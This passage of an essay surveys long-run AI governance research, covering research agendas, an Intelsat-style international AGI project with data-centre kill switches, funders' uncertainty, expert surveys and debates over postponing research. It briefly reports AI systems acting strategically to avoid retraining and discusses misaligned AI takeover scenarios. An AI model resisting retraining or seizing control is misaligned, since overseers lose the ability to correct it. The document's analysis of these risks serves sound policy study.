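| Dafoe | Technical landscape, AI politics, ideal governance | Context and references | Deliberately sets no priorities |
| Karnofsky | AI alignment, AI strategy, speed of the transition | An application, a way to start, and who is working on it | Selects 11 questions |
| *Advanced AI Governance* | Clarifying the problem, identifying options, prescribing policy | Existing literature and gaps in it | Doesn't endorse the work it lists |
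| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Four scenarios for how governments respond | Some earlier work | Favours an eventual international halt |

Dafoe warned that his agenda could feel like a "firehose" and that newcomers might need several months to get up to speed. Convergence Analysis' *Crucial questions for longtermists* is similarly broad and is meant to serve as an aid to thought, a kind of agenda and a reading list. Broad surveys like these show researchers what they might work on, but not how to begin.

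Karnofsky covers far fewer questions but gives more help with each. One of his questions is what a realistic best case for the arrival of very powerful AI would look like. To answer it, he would write some cartoonishly simple stories that begin with safe AI and well-meaning people and end in a good future. He would then ask what makes most of them sound so bad, and work towards one he wouldn't be embarrassed to show someone. This is much closer to a procedure than "do magic", though it still depends heavily on judgement.

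Many questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* are more specific still. One is which computing hardware inspectors would need to monitor after governments had agreed to halt frontier AI development. An engineer could start on that, but only because the question takes the agreement for granted. If governments never agree, the answer will be much less useful. The team also admits that many of its questions are "one or two steps removed from well-scoped research projects", so much of the scoping remained to be done seven years after Dafoe's agenda.

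Most researchers seem to have worked on understanding the problem. *Advanced AI Governance* describes most work in the field as an attempt to reduce uncertainty about "strategic parameters", facts such as how AI will develop, who will deploy it and which policies are feasible. It found less organised work on concrete proposals. Dafoe's agenda also has about 19 pages on the technical landscape but only about four on ideal governance, the part closest to long-run governance. Space governance is at an even earlier stage. The funding proposal *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems* lists "scoping out" whether there is useful strategy and policy work to do on it among Forethought's likely topics for 2026.

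### From a superintelligence project to Intelsat

The question of who should govern a superintelligence project shows how far these methods can get. Its broadest version is what will happen once someone builds AGI. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) gives possible answers ranging from not much, because progress hits bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up, to a takeover by misaligned AI.

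Rose Hadshar and MacAskill had already studied a much narrower question in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They asked whether an international AGI project could work, leaving aside whether it is desirable. Specifically, they asked whether a country with a large technological lead had ever shared control of a technology that mattered both commercially and strategically, and if so, on what terms. People often compare AGI projects to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Hadshar and MacAskill chose Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite system, because they expect people to use AGI mainly commercially.

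In the early 1960s, the US could have built a satellite system alone. But it wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it didn't want the telephone company AT&T to have a monopoly. In 1964, the US, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to own the system together. Members' votes depended on their expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the US 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5% however many countries joined.

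The US could block any decision, but it couldn't make all of them alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the US plus another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans couldn't block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

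The interim agreements also required the members to negotiate permanent ones. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept a weak position at first and bargain from a stronger one later. The US would control the early choices, such as the type of satellite. Negotiations began in 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the US at 40% of the votes, however much it used the system, and transferred management from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat itself.

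Intelsat shows that such a project is possible and can start quickly. The interim agreements came only two years after the US law that created COMSAT, and the system covered every continent by 1969. Intelsat also shows that a dominant country can accept limits on its power and later give up its majority. But one success can't show how likely another would be, or whether an international AGI project is a good idea. Forethought leaves that question open, along with who should join, how members should divide votes and benefits, how to stop dangerous technology from spreading, and how to enforce the agreement.

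The comparison may be weakest on enforcement. Renegotiation was plausible in 1964 because everyone expected the US to lose its lead. Forethought acknowledges that the US might be less willing to make the same trade if it expected its dominance in AI to grow. And if the interim period produced superintelligence, whoever controlled it might be able to ignore the promise to renegotiate. AGI also has greater military importance than communications satellites. But the US relies on Taiwan and the Netherlands for advanced chips and the machines that make them, so its allies have more bargaining power than they did in 1964.

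Forethought's 2026 draft treaty proposes answers to several open questions. It gives the US 52% of the votes, and major decisions need both a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Permanent arrangements must follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. To guard against the US taking full control, it gives the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches for the data centres. It also divides the encrypted model among them, if technically feasible.

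A proposal this specific is easier to criticise. For instance, the design reserves 23% of the equity for later buyers, including companies, but only countries can vote. If companies bought the full 23% and the project counted only the countries' shares, the US would have 52 of the 77 votes, just over two-thirds. Only the rule about founding members would then stop the US from making major decisions alone. One more sentence in the design could fix this, but a reader would be unlikely to notice the problem in a general call for shared control.

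In one rival model, AGI development would stay with companies that have shareholders around the world and stronger corporate governance. Its supporters think it would be more practical than an Intelsat for AGI, especially if AGI arrives soon.

### Settling on a paradigm too early

The electricians who accepted Franklin's theory could still test it by experiment, but governance researchers have far fewer ways to find out that they have divided up their subject badly. If they settle on a framework too early, they could spend years answering questions that rest on a mistake.

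Breaking a question down may build in assumptions that turn out to be wrong. Someone who spends a year on voting shares in an AGI project modelled on Intelsat has already assumed that there will be one central project. Forethought admits that centralising AGI development may be both undesirable and avoidable, in which case the Intelsat model would be irrelevant. Even ordinary phrases such as "an AI" may suggest that future systems will be separate agents with stable goals, which they might not be.

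One reply is that researchers who state their assumptions openly can revise a framework much more easily than governments can repeal a law. The agendas also divide up the subject differently, which suggests that the field hasn't settled on one approach. The risk is probably greater for newcomers, who may learn the subject from a single agenda and never see the alternatives.

### Whether the answerable parts matter

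Researchers may answer the easy parts of a question and leave the part that matters unanswered. Karnofsky thought this was already happening in AI alignment in 2022. He saw plenty of research that fitted existing academic traditions but didn't necessarily address the hardest problems. Other research, in his view, was motivated by concern about catastrophe, but even very intelligent outsiders could hardly understand it. He thought a "vanishingly small" share of alignment research was both easy for newcomers to join and likely to help with the hardest parts.

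His remedy is to say in advance what people would do differently if they had the answer. This would expose many pointless questions, but it could also discourage work that has no obvious use yet. Someone at Forethought has complained that the group too often looks for solvable problems when it should be trying to understand what is confusing. His remedy is probably most useful for choosing between questions researchers already understand fairly well.

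### Shared blind spots

Publishing a tentative answer works best when the critics don't all think alike, which is hard to arrange in such a small field. In late 2025, Forethought had nine staff, six of them researchers, and one of them guessed that about 50 people worldwide spent significant time on this kind of work. Some staff worried that the group was becoming an echo chamber whose members had similar expectations about AI and tended to judge outcomes mainly by their effect on welfare.

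Suppose five researchers each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and both answers seem equally likely beforehand. If they work independently and all agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If all five took their answer from the same essay, the chance that they are right is still 70%.

Forethought's staff disagree about a lot, including how likely an AI takeover is, whether AI systems should have rights, and how much work can wait. The group has also tried to recruit people with different views. But one manager thought it would be frustrating to work every day with people whose basic assumptions were very different, and preferred to invite them for a week or so. That may be sensible, since a team that constantly argues about fundamentals won't get much done, but a week may not be long enough to change anyone's mind.

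A commenter on Flynn's post suggested funding several independent teams, each with people such as a machine-learning expert, an investor, a game theorist and a historian, and seeing whether the teams agreed about anything. The same approach could test ways of breaking down a vague question. If separate teams started with the same question and broke it into similar parts, those parts would be less likely to reflect one group's habits of thought.

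## The case that research cannot yet tell us what to do

Researchers can break a question down well and still not learn what anyone should do about it. Even if several teams agreed on how an international AI project should divide its votes, a funder would still have to decide whether to support such a project. Sceptics think research is a long way from settling such choices.

Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave one detailed sceptical account in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021). He wrote that since about 2015 he had struggled to find enough good grants to spend money as quickly as he wanted. He was writing for longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, and he gave his own views rather than his employer's.

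### Muehlhauser's three bottlenecks

The first bottleneck was a lack of people. Muehlhauser guessed that a few thousand people in the world would describe themselves as mainly longtermist, compared with about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters in the US. Even fewer had the interests and skills for AI governance.

Most of his grants therefore went to people who, as far as he knew, weren't longtermists. That would have mattered less if he had known which intermediate goals to fund. These are nearer aims, such as a law or a company practice, that should improve the long-run outcome. The second bottleneck, he thought, was that the field lacked strategic clarity, meaning justified confidence about which of these goals would help and which would harm.

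Research might supply that clarity, but few longtermists were available to do it. The third bottleneck was that Muehlhauser found it difficult to define projects for other researchers, because people approach a question differently depending on which outcomes they have in mind. A trade specialist might write an excellent study of chip exports that left out what a longtermist funder needed to know.

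After hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field, Muehlhauser reported "very little consensus" on which goals would do more good than harm, or even on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He thought there might be less consensus than a few years earlier, possibly because more people had joined and brought more opinions. He and several others had tried to do research that would help, and he thought some of it had helped a little, such as studies of when powerful AI might arrive and of the supply chain for advanced chips. But he wasn't sure the field had much more clarity overall.

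This is discouraging, given Flynn's hope four years earlier that a little disentanglement would give many more people something useful to do. But it is one funder's impression of mostly private conversations, and some of the people he spoke to may have been right but unable to persuade the rest. Muehlhauser accepted that a funder could act without consensus, but he thought people disagreed because the questions were hard to settle with evidence. He didn't think the situation was permanent, and said there might be major breakthroughs within a few years. He advised longtermists to build skills and credibility that they could use once it was clearer what to do.

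### Policies that could help or harm

In Cotton-Barratt's model of unknown difficulty, the worst outcome is wasted effort. In governance, people can also achieve their goal and make things worse by doing so. Muehlhauser had described this problem a year earlier in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, using the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether achieving a goal would be good or bad in the long run.

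One of his examples was tighter AI regulation in the US and Europe, which might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, or increase it by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperating. An expert on getting laws passed couldn't tell a funder which to expect.

Muehlhauser used a hypothetical $1 million grant to illustrate how a risk of harm lowers expected benefit. Suppose the grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If it also has a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, leaving a 40% chance of no effect, the expected benefit falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units, or one unit for every $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to do good as harm, but a funder with better uses for the money will turn it down.

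In the same example, a study that revealed the outcome in advance would be valuable. The funder would then make the grant only in the 40% of cases where it helps, which would bring the expected benefit back up to 40 units, and would keep the $1 million the rest of the time. Sceptics doubt that anyone can do such a study yet.

Muehlhauser's own views show how easily a judgement about whether a policy helps or harms can reverse. In 2022 he weakly favoured policies to boost the US, such as subsidies for making chips. By 2023, he wrote in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, recent analyses had led him to weakly expect these policies to do more harm than good, partly because they would probably make advanced AI arrive sooner. He added that more analysis could change his mind again. This is partly a success for research, since it changed a funder's view. But anyone who campaigned for the subsidies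 in 2022 because of his earlier view might reasonably wonder whether to trust the new one.

### Complex cluelessness

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, examines a more general form of this predicament in *Cluelessness*. She starts with a case that she thinks poses no real problem. Helping an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, which changes which children they conceive and might eventually lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But walking past the old lady could lead to a dictator in the same way, and there is no reason to think either outcome more likely. The two possibilities therefore cancel out in the expected value of helping, even though the actual consequences could be enormous.

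The cancelling fails when we have some reasons to think that one act would have better long-run consequences, different reasons to think that the other would, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. One of her examples is a charity that hands out bednets to prevent malaria. Good evidence shows that the nets save children's lives. But saving them also affects the size of the population for generations, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they balance.

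AI regulation seems to fit this description. One argument is that slower development leaves more time to make AI safe, and another is that it lets less careful states take the lead. These arguments depend on different facts about different countries. It would be arbitrary to give each a 50% chance of being decisive just because neither is conclusive.

Greaves considers representing this state of mind with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In the case of the $1 million grant, suppose the evidence puts the chance of benefit at 40% but only narrows the chance of harm to somewhere between 10% and 50%. The expected benefit could then be anything from +30 units, which favours making the grant, to −10, which favours keeping the money. Three of the rules Greaves discusses for such cases don't help the funder choose. The funder may do either under the most permissive rule, while both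 choices are wrong under the strictest. Under the rule she finds most promising as an account of cluelessness, there is no definite answer about whether either is permissible.

One reply, which Greaves thinks may be correct, is that a rational person should just settle on a probability. A funder who put the chance of harm at 20% would expect 20 units of benefit and could carry on as usual. But another funder with the same evidence could settle on 45% and expect 5 units of harm.

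Greaves also points out that ordinary decisions, such as whether to have children or whether a government should raise taxes to pay for schools, have the same structure. Most people use their judgement in such cases and don't feel paralysed. This is a good answer to anyone who takes cluelessness as a reason to do nothing, since doing nothing also has unforeseeable consequences, but it doesn't show that people's judgement is any good. Someone who takes the wrong job usually finds out within a year or two, while long-run governance researchers rarely get such feedback. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

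### Wicked problems

Muehlhauser thought some lack of consensus was normal for almost any "wicked problem". The term comes from *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973), which contrasts wicked problems with "tame" ones, such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves. Someone with a tame problem knows what the task is and can tell when it is done.

Rittel and Webber wrote that nobody can state a wicked problem completely before having a solution in mind. If poverty comes from a lack of skills, for example, the problem is about education, but if it comes from poor health, the problem is about medical care. Control of a superintelligence project is similar. People who mainly fear that one country will rule the world tend to want shared control, while people who mainly fear theft may want a single, heavily guarded project.

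Work on a wicked problem also has no natural end. Planners stop because they run out of time, money or patience. This makes Cotton-Barratt's model hard to apply, because no amount of work completely solves such a problem.

Rittel and Webber also gave reasons to doubt the methods for breaking questions down. They thought that every wicked problem is essentially unique, so planners of a new subway shouldn't simply copy San Francisco's, however similar the two cities look. Likewise, an AGI project could differ from Intelsat in the respect that matters most. They also warned that solving a small part of a problem can make the larger problem harder. An organisation that computerises its paperwork saves money but becomes more attached to its existing structure. In the same way, a very good voting rule for a central AGI project might discourage people from asking whether the project should exist.

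All this supports the stronger claim that governance questions may never acquire a paradigm, because people won't agree on a standard for judging solutions. Rittel and Webber argued that many people are equally entitled to judge the solution to a social problem, that none of them has the power to set the rules, and that their verdicts will differ with their interests and values. They also thought social science had no theory of which distribution of wealth is best for a diverse society. If they were right, a century of research on who should own other solar systems might improve the arguments on every side without bringing the sides closer to agreement.

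This may well be true of the hardest questions, but Rittel and Webber's argument covers too much to single out long-run governance. They counted nearly all public policy problems as wicked, including the route of a freeway and the adjustment of a tax rate, and research on roads and taxes is useful. For such problems they recommended a process of argument in which the participants gradually work out what the problem is and what might be done about it. Researchers can contribute to such an argument without sharing a paradigm. Wickedness also can't be the whole explanation for what Muehlhauser saw, because he thought it had been easier to reach agreement, or at least clarity, on preventing pandemics, which is also public policy.

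### Conclusions that nobody can check soon

Rittel and Webber concluded that wicked problems leave little room for trial and error. A city can't, for example, build a freeway just to see how it works and then easily remove it. They also concluded that the full effects of a solution may take generations to appear. Researchers on long-run governance often have even less evidence, because the AI systems and institutions they write about don't exist yet. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this makes it hard for researchers to check whether their conclusions match reality, and advises people who need clear feedback to think twice about the career. Forecasts could partly substitute for that feedback, but Muehlhauser wasn't sure that anyone can make accurate ones over such long periods.

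Even after a policy takes effect, people can disagree about what effect it had. In Rittel and Webber's example, a city hires more police and the number of offences still goes up. Supporters can reply that it would have gone up even more without the extra officers, or that it's too early to tell. Suppose that governments license AI developers and there is no catastrophe for 20 years. Both supporters and opponents of licensing would have expected this, so supporters will credit the licences and opponents will say that the danger was never real.

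Rittel and Webber thought that planners, unlike scientists, have "no right to be wrong", because other people have to live with their mistakes. That gives lawmakers much more reason for caution than researchers, whose papers do little harm unless a government acts on them.

Some feedback does arrive early. Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen of Open Philanthropy report in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025) that researchers can now study behaviour they had long predicted, such as AI systems acting strategically to avoid retraining. But even evidence about existing systems can be hard to interpret. Open Philanthropy had funded the groups behind two papers on AI and biological weapons. One found that language models could help people with little or no lab training develop new pathogens. The other found that current models didn't substantially increase the risk of an attack. The papers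 looked at somewhat different conditions, so both could be right, but a legislator who read only one would get a very different impression depending on which it was.

80,000 Hours is more hopeful. Partly because of macrostrategy research, people now work on a wider range of AI risks, including engineered pandemics and the gradual loss of human influence over society. Nobody knows which risks will turn out to be real, so 80,000 Hours considers it robustly valuable to prepare for more of them. This argument is convincing for monitoring and research, which rarely do much damage, but less so for laws, because a law that reduces one risk can increase another.

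### Whether anyone had really tried

Weeatquince, a commenter on Muehlhauser's 2021 post, doubted that the problem was as hard as Muehlhauser thought, and believed that almost nobody had worked on it. Weeatquince had helped governments make long-term decisions and expected to see the usual first steps, such as lists of plausible goals, scenario planning and tabletop exercises, in which people act out a possible future, but found very little of this. When asked about gaps in research, people in the field repeatedly told weeatquince that policy research wasn't happening or was some other organisation's job. If that was right, the lack of progress was only weak evidence about how tractable the problem is.

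Weeatquince had also found it fairly easy to think of a good intermediate goal, which was to make sure the people with most influence over AI are well equipped to make good decisions when it matters. This led to specific policies, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI systems. Weeatquince would have been surprised if other longtermists disagreed.

Muehlhauser replied that some did. People disagreed even about goals like making governments generally smarter about AI, although some of the objectors thought this would be unimportant rather than harmful. He agreed that little of this planning work was going on at any given time, but said people had done a fair amount over the years that was never made public. It had usually failed to convince people who didn't already sympathise with its conclusions.

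Years of unconvincing attempts are some evidence that the problem is hard. But only a small circle has seen those attempts, so outsiders can't judge whether they were any good, and later researchers can't learn from their mistakes. Some of the missing groundwork has since been published, including the literature review *Advanced AI Governance*, but readers still have to choose among the proposals the review collects.

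### Whether agreement has grown

Open Philanthropy also paid for a more systematic look at the disagreement. For its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), the think tank Rethink Priorities contacted 229 people it believed were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 of them (47%) responded in October and November 2022. They answered five questions:

- What is your "theory of victory", meaning your main plan for how humanity could manage transformative AI and get good, lasting results?
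- How would you feel about funding for each of 53 possible intermediate goals?
- What other intermediate goals would you suggest?
- How likely is an existential catastrophe from AI?
- When will people develop transformative AI?

The survey's public announcement doesn't include the spread of answers. Rethink Priorities put the results in a separate folder with rules about sharing them. Readers had to request access until July 2023, when the folder was opened to anyone with the link, but the rules still apply. Restricting sharing may be reasonable if some answers are sensitive, but it limits the survey's use in public debate. The sample is also narrow, so any agreement among respondents could partly reflect a shared outlook.

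By April 2023, Muehlhauser was willing to name 12 US policies that he tentatively thought would help, including licences for developing the most capable AI models and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. He warned that each policy could do more harm than good, and that many experts opposed each one. The economist Tyler Cowen accepted some of the ideas if regulators applied them liberally, but he thought that requiring security features on advanced chips sounded like a proposal for "a complete surveillance society".

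People agreed much more about what AI companies should do in the near term. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports overwhelming support among 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society for practices such as outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. The experts probably agreed partly because supporting an audit doesn't require an opinion about who should control superintelligence.

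Berger and Oehlsen reported a similar split in 2025, with greater agreement about some of the worst risks from AI but still "substantial uncertainty and expert disagreement" about matters including how different policies would affect those risks. Open Philanthropy responded by funding people who disagreed with it and with each other.

In the largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after reading each other's reasons. For most risks, the experts gave the main responsibility to governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, and to the developers of general-purpose AI. They agreed much less about which risks were most concerning. Each expert chose three top concerns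 from a list of 24, so if the choices had been evenly spread, 12.5% of experts would have chosen each risk. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power, chosen by 23.5%.

The experts also expected that "pragmatic" efforts would reduce all 24 risks. They put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5% if organisations and governments carried on as usual, and at about 12% with such efforts. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately described these efforts only briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Two experts who gave the same answer could therefore have had incompatible laws in mind.

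Saeri and colleagues' questions about AI welfare caused the most confusion. The severity scale had no category for harm to AI systems, so they told experts to adapt the one for human and civil rights, which many found difficult. When the experts said who was responsible, some were thinking of harm to AI systems and others of harm to people. Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of their main figures.

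A smaller Delphi study of European AI governance, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), also found agreement on several priorities. Experts considered democratic input desirable, but when they had to rank priorities they favoured more technical measures, such as regulating computing power. They were split on the importance of the EU's Data Governance Act. On a five-point scale, 26% chose one of the two lowest ratings, 37% the middle one and 37% one of the two highest. The scores imply that only 19 people answered that question.

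*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a high level of agreement among AI researchers on which technical safety research to do. Its contributors set out to summarise points of agreement, so it isn't a neutral measure of how much researchers agree. They also warn that better tools for managing risk do little by themselves to distribute benefits fairly or keep power in check, the concerns closest to long-run governance.

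Some policy researchers try to work around the disagreement. In 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter calling on governments to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, assessed the letter's claims and then, with several colleagues, published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. A low-regret policy should be worth having whichever side of a dispute turns out to be right.

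Choosing low-regret policies is a practical way to deal with sign uncertainty. In Muehlhauser's example, cutting the chance of harm from 20% to 5% would raise the expected benefit of the grant from 20 units to 35, even if the chance of success stayed the same. But someone still has to judge which policies are low-regret, and this approach doesn't settle the biggest choices. In 2021, Muehlhauser described the choice between faster and slower AI progress as unsettled, and people were still arguing about it five years later.

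## Whether to work on these questions now or leave them until later

People who can't tell which policies would help could wait. Later researchers will know more about how AI has developed, and AI systems may do much of their work. Some researchers would therefore postpone most long-run questions and concentrate on decisions that people have to make soon. Others reply that this help may come too late, or that some of the best options will be gone by then.

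### The just-in-time argument

Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar made the case for postponing in *Which questions can't we punt?*, a memo they posted in February 2026. People don't have time to study every open question about AI strategy, but AI systems and wider human interest should eventually make far more research possible. Vaintrob and her colleagues focus on what they call the early period, which ends a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times its present level. They guessed that this would take about five years, or perhaps anywhere from 1.5 to 15, so the early period could end as early as 2027 or as late as 2041.

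Cotton-Barratt's model of unknown difficulty usually favours early work, but it also shows why a hundredfold increase matters so much. In the earlier example, after 100 researcher-years without success, another 100 would have about a 10% chance of solving a solvable question. But if 10,000 more researcher-years were coming before anyone needed the answer, the same 100 would add about 1% to the total instead of doubling it, and would raise the chance of having an answer in time by only about 0.14 percentage points.

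On this view, work on an important and neglected topic should also inform a decision that people will face during the early period, or help them get useful AI research sooner. Vaintrob and her colleagues assume by default that questions about a later stage can wait, then look for reasons to make exceptions. They would still spend a little time on a rough first answer, in case they have misjudged what can wait. They recommend this approach for a good share of the field's effort, but not all of it.

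Vaintrob and her colleagues give another reason for postponing: nobody may be able to think usefully about the very distant future yet. To decide what a good distant future looks like and work backwards to what people should do now, researchers would have to reason through several eras, each unlike the present and full of options. Vaintrob and her colleagues doubt that the conclusions would be trustworthy, and suggest stopping at a "foresight horizon". For example, researchers might look ahead to the point where the world economy has grown a hundredfold and ask which starting positions make things likely to go well until then. Most of the change still to come would lie beyond that point.

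The further away a period is, the more general a question about it has to be to stay on their list. This table shows how they would divide three areas:

| Area | Postpone | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Space governance | How to split up galaxies and enforce the split | Useful concepts, coalitions around some ideas, and some scoping |
| Law for superintelligent agents | Designing legal systems in which people could live alongside them | Rules for weaker AI systems, and what legal systems do for society now |
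| AI welfare | Which ways of deploying AI systems improve their welfare, and exactly how companies should respond to what the systems report about themselves | When AI systems might matter morally, which decisions could be hard to reverse, and provisional protections |

The last column could include many kinds of work. For instance, MacAskill's proposal for a shared understanding that simply seizing resources in space is illegal could count as building a coalition. Vaintrob and her colleagues also include some work on basic concepts, partly because AI systems may learn to do research within an existing set of concepts before they can invent good new ones. One example is the question of how beings of vastly different abilities could relate to each other in healthy ways. The answer may not matter until much later, but finding it could take many years of thought.

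### How much the risk of redundancy should count

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, agreed in the memo's comments that timing matters but thought that uncertainty weakens the argument considerably. Suppose there is a 50% chance that later researchers do more than 100 times as much work on a topic before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that they add nothing appreciable. Work done today would lose over 99% of its value in the first case and none in the second, so its expected value would fall by about half. If the first case had a 90% chance instead, the expected value would fall to roughly a tenth.

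Halving a topic's value often won't change what someone should do. A researcher may be far better suited to one topic than another, and Ord thought that the best topic in one category could easily be more than twice as good as the best in another. He concluded that timing should be one factor in choosing a topic, but shouldn't rule out whole areas.

His argument also covers how a field should divide its effort. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit of work on a topic is inversely proportional to the work already done on it. Take two equally important topics, A and B, and let p be the chance that later work makes current work on B redundant. If people have put a units of work into A and b into B, the next unit is worth about 1/a on A and (1 − p)/b on B. Someone could do more good by switching topics unless these values are equal, which happens when b = (1 − p) × a. So for every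 100 researcher-years on A, B should get about 50 if p is 50% and about 10 if p is 90%, and even 10 is much more than a quick first answer would take.

Ord wondered how much this depended on his assumption that later researchers would do either an overwhelming amount of work or none. It doesn't seem to depend on it much. Suppose they are equally likely to add nothing, ten times as much work as we have done, or 100 times as much. Under logarithmic returns, extra work now keeps all its value in the first case, 1/11 in the second and 1/101 in the third, which averages about 37%. Nearly all of that comes from the case in which nobody adds anything, so the most important thing to estimate is the chance of getting hardly any help.

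Cotton-Barratt accepted the arithmetic but had two objections. One was that Ord treats the risk of redundancy as a simple discount. If our work matters only when later help fails to arrive, we should estimate how much it would achieve in that situation. Cotton-Barratt expected worlds without later help to go worse than others, but he wasn't sure whether researchers would have more or less influence over them. With a 90% chance of redundancy, the value of working now would fall by a factor of about three if our work did three times as much good as usual in those worlds, and by a factor of more than 20 if it did only a third as much.

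Cotton-Barratt also objected to Ord's view that people can rarely be more than 90% confident that help will arrive in time. He replied that if AI leads to enormous progress in many areas, some research will become so easy that someone will almost certainly do it. Similarly, he said, people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that the world would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon.

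They would have been right about the capacity, but that doesn't mean anyone will use it for a particular question. The world has far more researchers than it did in 1750, yet hardly any of them study space governance with the very long run in mind. This somewhat supports Ord, although research by future AI may be so cheap that even obscure questions get plenty of it.

Ord agreed that imagining the world without help is technically the right method, but was unsure how much difference it would make. He still doubted that there were many topics on which people could be more than 90% confident of timely help. People outside the AI companies might not have access to the best tools. AI systems might become excellent engineers well before they become good philosophers. And researchers might need an answer early, because other people need time to get used to a new idea.

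Much of the disagreement between Cotton-Barratt and Ord is about which case to treat as normal. Cotton-Barratt starts from a world in which better research tools arrive before the most radical changes and then considers exceptions, while Ord gives the exceptions much more weight from the start. They agree that it could be important to make it more likely that the tools arrive in time to help. Another commenter wondered whether Forethought should do strategy research at all or instead focus on making sure that handing it over to AI goes well, but added that the two may overlap, since it is easier to delegate work that you know how to do yourself.

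### When aligned superintelligence would come too late

Some people would go further and postpone nearly everything except AI alignment. They argue that if superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and our other answers won't matter, and if it is aligned, people can use it to find those answers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept this argument for some problems. They see limited value in searching harder for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster, or in preparing now for nanotechnology, although they would like a few people to develop expertise in nanotechnology.

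Other problems may arise before AI can help solve them. During an intelligence explosion, when each advance in AI speeds up further AI research and progress becomes enormously faster, a small group might use moderately advanced AI to take complete control of a country. Nobody could then ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, since AI systems could take over more easily with powerful people helping them. This is consistent with the just-in-time argument, and Vaintrob and her colleagues also list coups and the concentration of power among the problems to examine early.

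Sometimes people can delay a problem instead of solving it early. For example, countries could agree not to send probes to settle other solar systems, at least for a limited time or unless the missions have wide approval. This would give people time to use superintelligence to work out how to govern those places. Someone would have to design and negotiate the ban soon, but they wouldn't need to know who should eventually own what.

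An opportunity to help with a problem can also close long before the problem arrives. For instance, countries are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and these could affect how many armed drones they build later. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, based mostly on correspondence with senior international civil servants. They noted that the last significant agreement had remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so a rule about mining asteroids could become a precedent for much larger claims.

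The evidence since then is mixed. The UN working group on space resources may finish by 2027, but its recommended principles would be much weaker than a treaty. It is hard to know whether a rule about ice on the Moon would influence anyone dividing up other solar systems after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that it could. But they think states might accept a clause requiring broad international consent for missions beyond the solar system, because few people are currently arguing about such missions.

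Precedents may be a better reason to work on digital minds now, given the bills already introduced in several US states. A commenter on the memo thought the best reason for early work on AI welfare was to avoid locking in bad norms. Vaintrob and her colleagues would keep questions about which decisions could be hard to reverse, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* goes further and recommends research into which rights digital beings should have. One possibility is a right to leave certain conditions permanently, which might mean banning the restart of a saved copy of a mind that had objected to being restarted.

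Some delays would remain even if AI did all the research instantly. During the COVID pandemic, US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine nearly a month after the companies announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings may have been partly responsible for the delay. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn about a new subject. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in their jobs for years, so the people in charge during an intelligence explosion may be whoever already held those jobs when it began.

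To show how serious this could be, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the changes of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years, while people think and hold meetings at their usual speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. AI advisers might make up for some of the lost time, but only if leaders trust them and can use them.

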